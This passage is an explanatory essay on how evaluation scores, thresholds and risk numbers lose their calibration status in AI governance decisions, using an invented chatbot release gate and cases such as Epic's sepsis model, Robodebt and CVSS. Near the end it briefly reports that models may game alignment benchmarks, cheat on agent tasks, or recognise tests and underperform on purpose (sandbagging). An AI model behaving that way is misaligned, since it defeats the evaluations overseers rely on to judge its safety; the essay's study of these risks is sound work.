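# How provisional numbers keep or lose their status in automated AI governance decisions

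## What calibration status is and how a number loses it

AI governance is the set of rules and procedures that companies and public bodies use to decide whether to build, release or restrict AI systems. Many of these decisions depend on numbers. An evaluation, or eval, scores what a system can do or tends to do. A person or program then compares the score with a threshold, the value at which the decision changes.

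One number may come from months of testing and another from a guess that an engineer typed in to get a script running. They look alike on the page but deserve very different amounts of trust. To tell them apart, a reader needs to know each number's calibration status, which is how well anyone has checked it, against what, when, for which use, and with what error.

### An invented release gate

Suppose a company puts its new chatbot through a release gate, an automated check that a system must pass before deployment. The gate allows harmful content in at most 3% of outputs. The evaluation team sends the chatbot 400 test prompts, and a judge model (one that scores another model's outputs) flags 8 of the replies, or 2.0%, as harmful. A script compares 2.0 with 3, writes "passed" in the release log, and the chatbot ships.

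The log doesn't record where the numbers came from. The evaluation team had checked how well the judge catches harm on only 16 outputs that people had labelled harmful. Nobody had checked how often the judge flags harmless outputs, so the team assumed it never does. The policy lead had borrowed the 3% limit from an older product and written "to be revisited" next to it.

Any of this could make the result look better or worse. If the judge catches only half of the harmful replies, the 8 flags imply about 16 harmful replies, and the rate is 4%, which is over the limit. If the judge wrongly flags 1 harmless reply in 100, about 4 of the 8 flags are mistakes, and the chatbot is safer than it looks. If the policy lead had revisited the limit and set it at 1.5%, the chatbot would have failed with the same 8 flags. The release may still have been the right decision, but a colleague who opens the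 log six months later cannot tell this pass from one based on a thorough test.

False precision means presenting or using a number as more exact or better tested than its evidence allows. Its familiar form is an extra digit. In a run of 400 replies, a single flag changes the rate by a quarter of a percentage point, so "2.0%" suggests a finer resolution than the test has. The word "passed" is worse, even though it contains no digits, because it doesn't prompt readers to ask how close the result was or what it was based on.

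### Two meanings of "calibration"

In metrology, the science of measurement, calibration means comparing an instrument with a reference. The JCGM, the international committee that publishes the field's standard vocabulary, defines it as an operation in two steps. The first establishes, under specified conditions, how the instrument's readings relate to the values of a measurement standard, including the uncertainties of both. The second uses that relation to turn later readings into measurement results. If a kitchen scale shows 102 grams for a 100-gram reference weight, and the same offset holds at other weights, the cook can subtract 2 grams from later readings. The result of a calibration can also be a statement, a function, a curve or a table rather than a single correction, according to the vocabulary's notes, which *What is a calibration?* reprints.

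At the release gate, human labels serve as the reference weight and the judge's flags are the readings. The team did part of step one, using 16 harmful outputs and no harmless ones, and skipped step two, so the 2.0% is a raw reading.

Statisticians use "calibrated" differently. They call a forecaster calibrated when stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Work on language models mostly follows this usage. For example, *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes calibration as correcting the size of an uncertainty signal against actual outcomes.

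A number can have one of these properties without the other. A forecaster who announces the long-run average chance of rain every morning is statistically well calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. The judge in the example only answers yes or no, so it gives no probabilities to compare with frequencies, but a team can still calibrate it against human labels as it would a scale. A developer who describes a score as "calibrated" could mean either property, so it helps to ask which. Calibration status covers both because each depends on comparing the number with something outside it, and that comparison holds only for the conditions under which it was made. A judge that agrees with human reviewers on short English replies may do much worse on long replies in Turkish.

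### Error size is not status

Standard statistical tools can measure some of the doubt about the 2.0%. The 400 prompts are a sample, and another 400 would have produced a somewhat different count. A 95% confidence interval for 8 flags in 400 runs from about 1.0% to 3.9%, and the upper end is already above the limit.

Suppose the company now runs 40,000 prompts and the judge flags 800. The rate is again 2.0%, and the interval shrinks to between 1.9% and 2.1%, which makes the number look very solid. The extra prompts reduce sampling error, but they tell the team nothing new about the judge's accuracy. The catch rate is still estimated from 16 outputs, and there is still no data on the false-alarm rate. If the judge misses half of the harm, the true rate is near 4%, far outside the interval.

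*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) reviews how experts in many fields convey doubt. It distinguishes direct uncertainty, which concerns the number itself, from indirect uncertainty, which concerns the quality of the evidence behind it. Its example is a coin that somebody flips and covers. The chance of heads is one half, or about 51% if the coin started heads-up, and one can argue over that last percentage point. But if the person who supplied the coin is a trickster, it may have two heads. Calculating the chance to more decimal places does not address that possibility, and van der Bles and colleagues remark that confidence in one's model of the coin is not easily expressed as a number. They also point to NUSAP, Funtowicz and Ravetz's older scheme for reporting figures, which records a number's spread separately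 from its "pedigree" (the P in the name) so that a small spread is not mistaken for a good pedigree.

A team still needs to record calibration status after quantifying its doubt about the judge, although a statistician might argue that status is only error nobody has quantified. Putting probability distributions on the judge's catch rate and false-alarm rate is good practice because it widens the interval to reflect doubt about both. But where there are no data on false alarms, the choice of distribution is itself an assumption. A single interval also hides which inputs were measured and which were guessed, and the team needs to know that to decide what to test next.

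Four labels are enough to describe the status of a parameter. A parameter here is any number that a decision process uses as an input, such as a weight, an error rate or a threshold.

| Status | Meaning | At the release gate |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed | Somebody chose the value without testing it | The false-alarm rate of zero |
| Provisional | Some evidence supports the value, but somebody still has to check or revise it | The judge's catch rate, from 16 harmful outputs; the 3% limit, from an older product |
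| Validated | Somebody has tested the value against a suitable reference for its present use | Nothing yet; a catch rate from several hundred labelled outputs typical of this chatbot might qualify |
| Expired | The validation no longer applies, because time has passed or conditions have changed | That same catch rate, once the company swaps in a newer judge model |

The labels describe how a number has been checked, not its value. An assumed number can be exactly right. If a careful study establishes that the judge catches 60% of harmful replies, give or take 3 points, that figure is validated even though the judge is poor. An expired number may also still be right, since the new judge may be as good as the old one, but nobody has checked.

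A number's calibration status also depends on how the number is used. The count of 8 flags is beyond dispute as a count of flags, and becomes doubtful only when somebody reads it as the rate of harmful outputs. A threshold is partly a policy choice, and there is no true value to compare it with. But a company can test the reasoning behind it, for instance by checking whether products that came in just under a 3% limit went on to cause a tolerable amount of harm.

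The scale is weakest at the border between provisional and validated. Sixteen outputs make a small test. Even if the judge had caught all 16, its true catch rate could be as low as about 83%, because a judge with that rate would still catch all 16 one time in twenty. Whether 160 would be enough depends on how close the result is to the limit and how much harm a mistake would do, so no definition can set one size for every case. But before it sees the results, a team can at least write down how large a test it will require.

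### Uncertainty absorption

The log entry is a bare "passed" because organisations rely on compressed information. *Organizations* (1958; second edition 1993), by the organisation theorists James March and Herbert Simon, calls this compression uncertainty absorption, in which people draw inferences from a body of evidence and then pass on the inferences instead of the evidence.

*The absorption and multiplication of uncertainty in machine‐learning‐driven finance* (Hansen and Borch, 2021) retells March and Simon's example, in which somebody turns a pile of questionnaires into a statistical table. Readers of the table can check little more than whether it looks plausible, is consistent with itself and fits other reports. For the rest they have to trust the editing. March and Simon held that this trust must rest mainly on confidence in the source and knowledge of its biases, since readers cannot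 examine the evidence directly.

The release gate condenses evidence several times. A page of text becomes a flag, 400 flags become a rate, and the rate becomes a word. Some condensing is necessary, because a release manager with forty checks to review cannot read 400 replies for each. It does damage when it removes both the evidence and whatever would help the reader decide how far to trust the summary.

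A machine in the chain makes that decision harder. Hansen and Borch drew on 182 interviews in the finance industry, 45 of them with people who applied machine learning to investment, trading or risk management. They found that the models absorbed uncertainty about markets but introduced a new kind, because often not even specialists could explain how a model had reached its prediction. The fieldwork ended in 2020 and concerned trading firms, so it is not direct evidence about judge models, but the parallel is close. Someone reading an ordinary report can use what they know of its author's habits. The closest equivalent for the judge model is the test on 16 outputs, which the release log omits.

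Hansen and Borch also discuss a reply by the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who argued that absorbing uncertainty can increase it, since each decision can lead to others. At the company, a second product team might adopt the judge because the first product "passed" with it, and a third might take 2.0% as the normal rate for a safe chatbot. Three decisions would then depend on the 16 outputs, which two of the teams would never have heard of.

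In *Communicating Uncertainty*, an essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff argues that expert knowledge has little practical value unless its recipients know how sound it is, and that it can do harm if it creates unwarranted confidence. He also warns that experts who hedge too much may see their claims displaced by bolder ones with less support. A log with long caveats on every entry would not be much more useful than one that recorded only "passed".

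*A Framework for Heuristic Reasoning about Uncertainty*, an early AI paper by Cohen and Grinberg, proposed that reasoning programs attach "endorsements" to their hypotheses. These are explicit records of the reasons for believing or disbelieving a hypothesis, with rules for ranking them and for carrying them through each inference. A conclusion can then be passed on in short form with its grounds attached. Cohen and Grinberg compared this to a bureaucracy in which a piece of work moves to the next desk only after an official has endorsed it.

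### Where status disappears

There are five points at which a number can lose its status, and a repair at one of them does nothing for the others.

1. Nobody records it. The false-alarm rate of zero appears nowhere in the company's files. The script simply contains no term for false alarms, so a later reader has no line to question.
2. Somebody records it only in prose. "To be revisited" stands next to the 3% in a policy document, where a person might notice it, but the script reads in the 3 and nothing else. Caveats in model cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's tests and limits, are open to the same loss.
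3. It drops out at a handoff, the point at which one person, program or AI agent passes a result to the next. The evaluation team's own report mentions the 16 outputs. The gate accepts a single field from that report, the rate.
4. The decision-maker ignores it. Suppose the gate did receive the words "catch rate: provisional". Unless somebody has written a rule for what a provisional input should change, the script will pass the chatbot as before, and a manager with a launch date may do the same.
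5. Nobody updates it. The company replaces the judge model, and the old label stays on the new one. It can also go wrong the other way round: a team revisits the 3%, confirms it and forgets to delete the note, and colleagues learn that such notes mean nothing.

A number can lose its calibration status at a handoff even when nobody acts in bad faith. In September 2002 the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, which made a case for war. After the invasion, inspectors found no active weapons of mass destruction. The Butler Review, the official inquiry into the intelligence, concluded that nobody had deliberately distorted the dossier. But as van der Bles and colleagues recount, the original assessments had expressed uncertainty that the public version removed or did not make clear enough. A US Senate committee reached a similar conclusion about the American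 estimate of October 2002. The British inquiry found that the versions differed partly because the intelligence committee meant to offer a dispassionate assessment, while the government wanted a document it could use to argue for its policy. Release gates often have the same division of labour, with one team that measures the system and another that wants to ship it.

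## Documented cases of false precision

The inquiries into the Iraq dossier could compare drafts to see which caveats were missing from later ones. Few numbers are examined that closely, but five others have had some scrutiny from courts, a royal commission, hospital researchers, security engineers and a writer who searches government registers. These cases came to light because somebody looked, so they can show how a number loses its calibration status but not how often this happens. They differ most in how much anyone knew about the error at the start. A state laboratory had calculated the error of the breath test, while the British agency that uses AI to summarise safeguarding referrals has published no error rate.

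### Breath tests in Washington State

In Washington State, it is an offence to drive with a breath-alcohol concentration of at least 0.08 grams per 210 litres of breath. Prosecutors can show a jury a breath-test machine's reading. Appelwick (2013), writing for the state's Court of Appeals in *State of Washington v. King County District Court West Division*, notes that the State Patrol's toxicology laboratory calculates the reading's uncertainty as a confidence interval. The parties disputed whether prosecutors had to show the jury this interval too.

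Suppose a driver's average reading is 0.083 and the laboratory puts the standard uncertainty, roughly the typical size of the error, at 0.003. A 99% interval runs from about 0.075 to 0.091. If errors follow a bell curve and there is no other evidence, the chance that the driver was really below 0.08 is about one in six. A juror who sees only "0.083" cannot work that out, and may take the third decimal as a sign of care. The same uncertainty would make no difference for a driver with a reading of 0.120.

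Two defendants asked King County District Court to exclude their breath-alcohol results. A panel of judges heard four experts, including the state toxicologist, over five days in August 2010 and sided with the defendants. The court's *Order Suppressing Defendant's Breath-Alcohol Measurements* (2010) required prosecutors to present each result with its uncertainty.

The rule ended in July 2013, when the Court of Appeals decided that the law does not bar every breath result that comes without a statement of uncertainty. That was the only question on appeal. A defendant can still obtain the interval and argue from it, but it is now up to the defence to raise it, and the defence may not know that it exists.

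The laboratory had already worked out the uncertainty interval, so flagging it would only have meant printing a second figure next to the first. With a guard band, in this case a margin above 0.08 within which the state does not prosecute, jurors would not have had to consider the statistics at all. It is hard to say how many drivers either measure would have helped, since the interval matters only for readings close to the limit.

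Washington's courts later considered a much smaller discrepancy. The method the state toxicologist approved in 2010 takes the mean of four results, rounds it to four decimal places, and checks that the results lie within 10% of it. The state's Dräger machines cut off the extra digits instead of rounding. In 2024, the state's Supreme Court held in *State v. Keller* that a lower court was wrong to require the machine itself to do the calculation. Rounding and cutting off can differ by at most 0.0001, a thirtieth of the standard uncertainty in the invented example. The discrepancy is still a lapse in calibration status, because the machines didn't follow the procedure the state had approved.

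### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that damages organs, and early treatment saves lives. More than half of American hospitals and health systems use records software from Epic Systems, which also sells a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic reported in its documentation that the first version had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

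That range came from real data. Epic built the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. By 2021, the model had 170 customers, representing hundreds of hospitals.

The first independent test of the model came from Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, analyzed 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis, and found an AUC of 0.63. At Michigan's alert threshold, a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis. It therefore missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and seven of every eight flagged stays did not involve sepsis.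 Only 183 of the patients it caught had not received timely antibiotics, and these were the patients an alert could have helped.

Most of the gap comes from the two teams' different definitions of sepsis and of predicting it. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic counted the cases hospitals billed as sepsis and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and dropped scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh adds that Epic's analysis was not wrong. The 0.76 to 0.83 fairly measured how well the score tracks sepsis that doctors are about to recognise, but hospitals buy an early warning system to find cases their doctors have not yet noticed.

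The first version of the sepsis model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so its predictions could reflect a doctor's existing suspicion of sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that, in a later test, the model's accuracy was no better than chance when researchers gave it only data from before patients with sepsis had received any treatment or tests.

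According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, Epic objected that the 2021 study ignored the tuning that should come before deployment and used a low threshold suited to a team that wants to flag more patients. The threshold objection is reasonable as it applies to the number of alerts, but it doesn't affect the AUC, which covers every possible threshold, and a higher threshold would have missed even more cases. Epic also said that its customers' administrators could see the formula on their own systems and that customers could find the accuracy figures on a company website. Both statements are true, but because only customers had this access, outsiders could not check the figures. A hospital that kept the AUC without the definitions lost the most important information.

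The harm is hard to quantify. About 6,100 hospital stays at one health system had a false alert in under eleven months, and each alert took up someone's attention. The study did not measure deaths or delayed treatment, and doctors treated many of the patients the model missed.

Epic released a second version in 2022, with a different kind of model that each hospital can fine-tune on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. It outperformed the first version at all four, and this time Epic's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, fell within the range that outsiders found. The researchers also calculated the threshold score each site would need to catch 60% of cases.

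| Health system | Threshold that catches 60% of cases | AUC | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 0.92 | 20% |

A threshold validated at one site can be untested at another. Emory's threshold of 37 was solidly tested in Atlanta, but if Michigan copied it for use in Ann Arbor, Michigan would catch well under 60% of its sepsis cases and have no sign that anything was wrong.

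Even the good AUCs should be reported with their conditions. All four sites had fine-tuned the model, so the figures don't describe its performance without fine-tuning. They also exclude patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, who made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. The figures count each hospital stay once, but nurses see repeated scores during a stay. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives the model's second version an AUC of 0.86 by hospital stay and 0.62 by individual prediction, with about 24 false alerts for every true one.

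As of August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 organisations still ran the first version. There is little guidance on rechecking. The *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* from CHAI, an industry coalition, lists measures hospitals can use to test sepsis models. It has a field for how often to monitor each measure, but the field is blank for sensitivity, specificity and precision.

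### Robodebt

Robodebt, an Australian government scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits, ran from 2015 to 2019. It used arithmetic rather than AI, but it is relevant here because the mistake came before any computation. Officials took a number that measured one thing and treated it as a measure of another. A machine-learning system given the same number would have had the same flaw.

Benefits in Australia depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods, often a whole year. The scheme spread each figure evenly over the fortnights it covered, a method called income averaging, and compared the result with what people had reported while on benefits. If the average was higher, the difference could lead to a debt.

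A student might earn A$26,000 in a full-time job during the first half of the tax year, then stop work and claim a benefit for the second half. She truthfully reports no income for those 13 fortnights. Averaging assigns her A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, which is wrong for every fortnight even though the annual total is right and the division is exact. As a result, she appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on the benefit.

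Income averaging works only for people whose pay hardly varies. Peter Whiteford, a social policy scholar at the Australian National University, points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that steady pay is unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, and especially for students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. Like the false-alarm rate of zero at the invented release gate, the assumption of steady pay was implicit in the calculation and not stated separately where a reader could question it.

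Whiteford warned about income averaging in 2017, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*. Tribunal members struck down averaged debts in many individual cases while the Robodebt scheme continued, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The royal commission into the scheme found that the responsible minister had taken it to Cabinet in 2015 without the caveat that it needed a change in the law, although officials had told him this only weeks before. He has rejected the finding.

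The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded that income averaging, as the government used it, did not produce accurate results. In the preface to the final report, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes calls averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology". According to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*, the government had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The witnesses included mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

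A label reading "assumed: equal pay in every fortnight" would have made the problem visible to anyone who opened a file. It probably would not have stopped the scheme, since officials carried on despite stronger warnings. A rule might have stopped it, such as one requiring payslips or bank records before any debt notice went out on an averaged figure. The assumption would also have been easy to test, since Whiteford's analysis for the commission compared averaged with actual income using data from the government's own Department of Social Services.

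### CVSS scores for software flaws

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. An analyst answers multiple-choice questions, such as whether an attacker can exploit the flaw over a network or needs local access to the machine. In version 3.1, each answer has a numerical weight, and a formula combines the weights into a "base score".

One example is a flaw that leaks a small amount of information to an attacker with local access. The attack is easy and needs no special privileges or help from a user. The formula's ease-of-attack part is 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 2.52, and its damage part is 6.42 × 0.22, or about 1.41. They add up to 3.93, which the rules round up to 4.0.

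That rounding can affect whether a merchant meets a security standard. FIRST, the association of security teams that maintains CVSS, explains in its version 3.1 guide (archived as FIRST's *User Guide*) that the payment-card industry's security standard requires merchants that process cards to show that none of their systems has a flaw scoring 4.0 or more. A merchant with the flaw in the example would fail. If the designers had set the weight for "local access" at 0.50 instead of 0.55, the flaw would have scored 3.7 and the merchant would have passed.

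In *Towards Improving CVSS* (2018), Jonathan Spring, Art Manion and three colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute objected that CVSS turns ranked categories into precise numbers by a method its designers had neither explained nor defended. "Local" ranks as less dangerous than "network", but the ranking doesn't show by how much, and no measurement settles whether the value for "local" should be 0.55 or 0.50. The formula's decimals are therefore more precise than analysts' answers justify. *CVSS: Ubiquitous and Broken* finds no correlation between the scores and the flaws that attackers exploit. Analysts also often rate the same flaw differently the second time.

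The Carnegie Mellon group also complained that too many organisations treat the base score as the risk that a flaw poses to them, according to TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced*. The base score doesn't account for whether anyone is attacking the flaw or whether the affected machine matters. In the same guide that describes the 4.0 limit, FIRST also warns that CVSS measures severity and "should not be used alone to assess risk". But a compliance scan only compares the score with 4.0, so the written warning doesn't affect the result.

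Version 4.0, from 2023, puts part of the warning in the name of the score. A score based only on the flaw's fixed properties is now labelled CVSS-B. Analysts add a T if they used information about current threats and an E if they used information about their own environment, so a score that uses all three is a CVSS-BTE. The calculation always includes threat and environmental values, and according to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, the version 4.0 specification, any that the analyst leaves out default to the highest severity. A reader who sees "7.3 CVSS-B" can therefore tell from the label that the threat and environmental inputs are worst-case assumptions.

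This is the closest thing to a working status flag in the five cases, and it is a good design because it adds only three or four characters and stays with the number. It is also coarse. Under FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), the E is appropriate if the analyst has used any environmental input, so one answer gets the same letter as a complete set. The letters also show which inputs were used, but not how well anyone has tested the way the score combines them. Version 4.0 replaced the old formula with a lookup table based on experts' comparisons, which is easier to defend but still relies on judgement.

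Whether the letters change decisions depends on the rules that use the scores. In README's *CVSS 4.0 is shaking up vulnerability management*, Christopher Turner, an adviser to the US vulnerability database, says that organisations tend to rely only on the base metrics, and that this is "simply incorrect". A compliance rule that requires only a score below 4.0 treats a CVSS-B score the same as a CVSS-BTE score. Staff therefore probably spend time on flaws that don't threaten them while more urgent ones wait, though nobody has reliably measured this effect. In a follow-up paper, the Software Engineering Institute group proposes starting with the decision about what to do with a flaw and identifying the information needed to make it, instead of starting with a severity score.

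### AI summaries of safeguarding referrals

The Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS) keeps the lists of almost 110,000 people whom the law bars from working with children or vulnerable adults in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. When an employer refers somebody, a caseworker reads the evidence and decides whether the case should go further. In October 2026 the DBS published a transparency record for an AI tool that now summarises each referral arriving through its online portal. Illingworth (2026), in *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children*, quotes the record and notes that nobody has published how often the summaries are right.

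The tool uses three ready-made models, one to write the text, one to caption images and one to search for relevant passages. About 16 caseworkers use it for some 1,200 cases a month. The DBS tried it on invented data, then on 15 redacted training cases of up to 60 pages each, then on roughly 140 real cases. The agency stresses that caseworkers still review the evidence and make every decision.

A summary contains no score, but it condenses evidence in the same way as the release gate's "passed", and its reader needs to know how often it leaves out something that matters. A tool can affect people without deciding anything, and the government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* gives the example of software that turns handwriting into text. The software has no significant effect on the public when it is used in an archive, but if it reads application forms, poor performance on some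 styles of handwriting could change who succeeds.

The DBS lists omissions and over-reliance among the tool's risks. It relies on citations, automated checks, human verification and sampling to guard against errors. Illingworth sees a gap in the automated checks, which test whether the summary follows from the passages that the search retrieved. If the search never retrieves page 43, a summary can leave it out and still pass because it is faithful to the passages that were retrieved. The human checks could catch this only if the caseworker reads the file as thoroughly as before, and a summary at the top of the file makes that less likely.

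The two kinds of mistake also differ in how likely anyone is to notice them. When the DBS proposes to bar someone, it sends them a letter and the evidence, and they have eight weeks to respond. It sends no letter when a caseworker closes a case too early because the summary missed something.

The DBS could have used the 140 real cases to estimate how often the summaries left out something serious. If staff had compared each summary with its full file and found no serious omissions, the true rate could still have been as high as about 2%, because a perfect result on a small test leaves room for error, as with the judge model's 16 outputs. At 1,200 cases a month, that is about 25 referrals, and people could debate whether that number is tolerable. The DBS may have such a figure in its files, but the public and the people named in referrals do not have one.

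The Home Office has done such a check on the asylum interview summaries it produces with GPT-4o. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a briefing, describes this practice and argues that it could be unlawful. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that officials checked 203 summaries and 45 (22%) failed. That rate is weak evidence about the DBS tool, which uses different models on different documents. The Home Office has also not published the form its checkers used, so outsiders cannot tell a trivial failure from one that could cause an asylum claim to fail. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the error rate of such a tool must be negligible.

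### Lost knowledge and missing knowledge

In most cases, people knew a number's status but lost track of it, and nobody had measured the number.

| Case | What somebody knew, and later users did not get or act on | What nobody had measured or published |
|---|---|---|
| Breath tests | The confidence interval | Nothing that was in dispute |
| Epic Sepsis Model, first version | How Epic had defined sepsis and dated its onset | Accuracy at most of the hospitals that used it |
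| Robodebt | Warnings that averaging was unreliable and needed a change in the law | How far averaged income differed from actual income |
| CVSS | Which inputs the analyst had left at their defaults | Whether the weights and the 4.0 limit match real risk |
| DBS summaries | The results of the trial on real cases, if the DBS scored them | How often a summary leaves out something important |

A flag can directly repair only the losses in the middle column, where the information exists but must be attached to the number and kept there, as FIRST did with its letters. Robodebt is the exception, because the warnings reached people with the power to act on them. More labelling would not have helped there without a rule that made warnings affect the decision.

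For the gaps in the right-hand column, a flag can only mark the number as assumed. This is useful because the next person then knows there is a test to run, but a hospital that reads "not tested here" still has to decide whether to switch the alerts on. One option is to run the system silently first. The four health systems in the 2026 sepsis study did something similar. After the new model took over the alerts, they kept the old one scoring patients in the background, so they could compare the two directly without a second set of alarms.

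The DBS could do much the same. Caseworkers could triage 300 referrals, roughly a week's intake, without seeing the summaries, and colleagues could then compare their triage with the summaries. Finding no serious omissions would put the rate below about 1%.

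## Where unvalidated numbers enter evals, risk scores and classifiers

A trial of 300 referrals would estimate one error rate for one tool. The numbers behind most AI governance decisions can be wrong in several ways at once, and each kind of error needs its own check.

### Sampling error

When a test result is a proportion, such as the share of replies that a judge model flags, its standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is

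√(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the proportion and n is the number of prompts. For the release gate's 8 flags in 400, this is √(0.02 × 0.98 / 400) = 0.007, or 0.7 percentage points. The 3% limit is therefore less than one and a half standard errors above the score. Because of the square root, halving the error takes four times as many prompts.

The formula assumes that the prompts are independent, and test prompts often aren't. Suppose the evaluation team wrote 40 scenarios and reworded each one ten times. A chatbot that gives a harmful reply to one wording will probably give one to others, so the tenth wording adds little information. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the squared standard error by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items in each group and ρ is the correlation between them. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.3, the multiplier is 3.7. The standard error rises to about 1.3 points,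 and the 400 prompts give as much information as about 108 independent ones.

Repeated runs of the same task are also correlated. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, runs each AI agent six times on each task. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the agent has a 50% chance of success on each mixed task, the correlation between runs of the same task (ρ) is about 0.67, and six runs give only about as much information as 1.4 independent runs. Treating every run as independent would give a standard error less than half the true one.

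### Untested judges

When harm is rare, a judge's false alarms can outnumber the harmful replies it catches. A chatbot that never produced anything harmful would get a harm rate of 2.0% from a judge that wrongly flags 1 harmless reply in 50. A team can correct a score for false alarms and missed harm, but only after measuring both.

Developers can use an imperfect judge to compare two versions of a model if it makes the same errors on both. But suppose 4% of each version's replies are harmful, and the judge catches three quarters of the old version's harmful replies but only half of the new version's, because the new version writes longer replies. The score falls from 3% to 2%, and the new version looks safer although only its style has changed.

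Human review of the judge's flags can correct false positives, but it can't find the cases the judge missed. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag runs in which an agent may have cheated to get its score, and several people then review the flagged runs. A cheating run that isn't flagged keeps its score. To estimate how often that happens, reviewers would also have to read a random sample of unflagged runs.

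### Validity

A test is valid if it measures the property the decision depends on. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) discusses an app that claims to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, with "99.8% accuracy". If 2 people in 1,000 have melanoma, a program that always answers "no melanoma" is also 99.8% accurate, though it never finds a cancer. Accuracy also counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad, which is a value judgement few patients would agree with.

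The EU's AI Act leaves such judgements largely to developers. It requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" from high-risk systems, such as many medical devices, without defining "appropriate". Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found no adopted standard, guideline or court decision that defines it. They expect the European standard now in preparation to cover how developers choose and document their measures, but not how many errors are acceptable. Developers will have to justify their choice of measure in writing, which should deter the crudest uses of "99.8%", but in most cases they will also assess their own compliance.

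A test can also lose its validity. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that it's hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game these tests. If it did, last year's benchmark may be invalid for this year's model even with the same questions, a case of expired validation in the terms used for the release gate.

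### Elicitation

Elicitation is the work testers do to get a model's best performance, for example by improving the prompt, adding tools or allowing more attempts. A low score can mean that the model lacks an ability or that the testers elicited it poorly.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of memory flaw, in a security benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. A project called Naptime then gave the same model a new scaffold, the software that supplies a model with tools and manages its steps. With it, the model exploited 71% of them on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. GPT-4 Turbo is now long out of date, but the example still shows that a confidence interval around a score doesn't account for how much a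 new scaffold could raise it.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evals can set a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound. They say testers could in principle assess misuse if they were better than any likely attacker at getting dangerous help out of the model, but they doubt that current testing meets this standard. Being better than attackers doesn't help testers assess a model acting on its own, because the model might use abilities that no tester found. It might also recognise a test and underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

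Their conclusion is logically sound, but a failure after months of skilled effort is better evidence than a failure after one afternoon. A low score therefore needs a record of the effort behind it, including the scaffold, the number of attempts and the computing budget. METR chooses a scaffold and fixes spurious failures on a small separate set of tasks before the main test.

Even good elicitation can't establish an upper bound on a model's abilities if the tasks are too easy. In June 2026, METR ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound (METR, 2026). The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve, and METR reported that it could not set a bound with these tasks. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgment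 partly on background trends and information from Anthropic.

### Transfer to a new population

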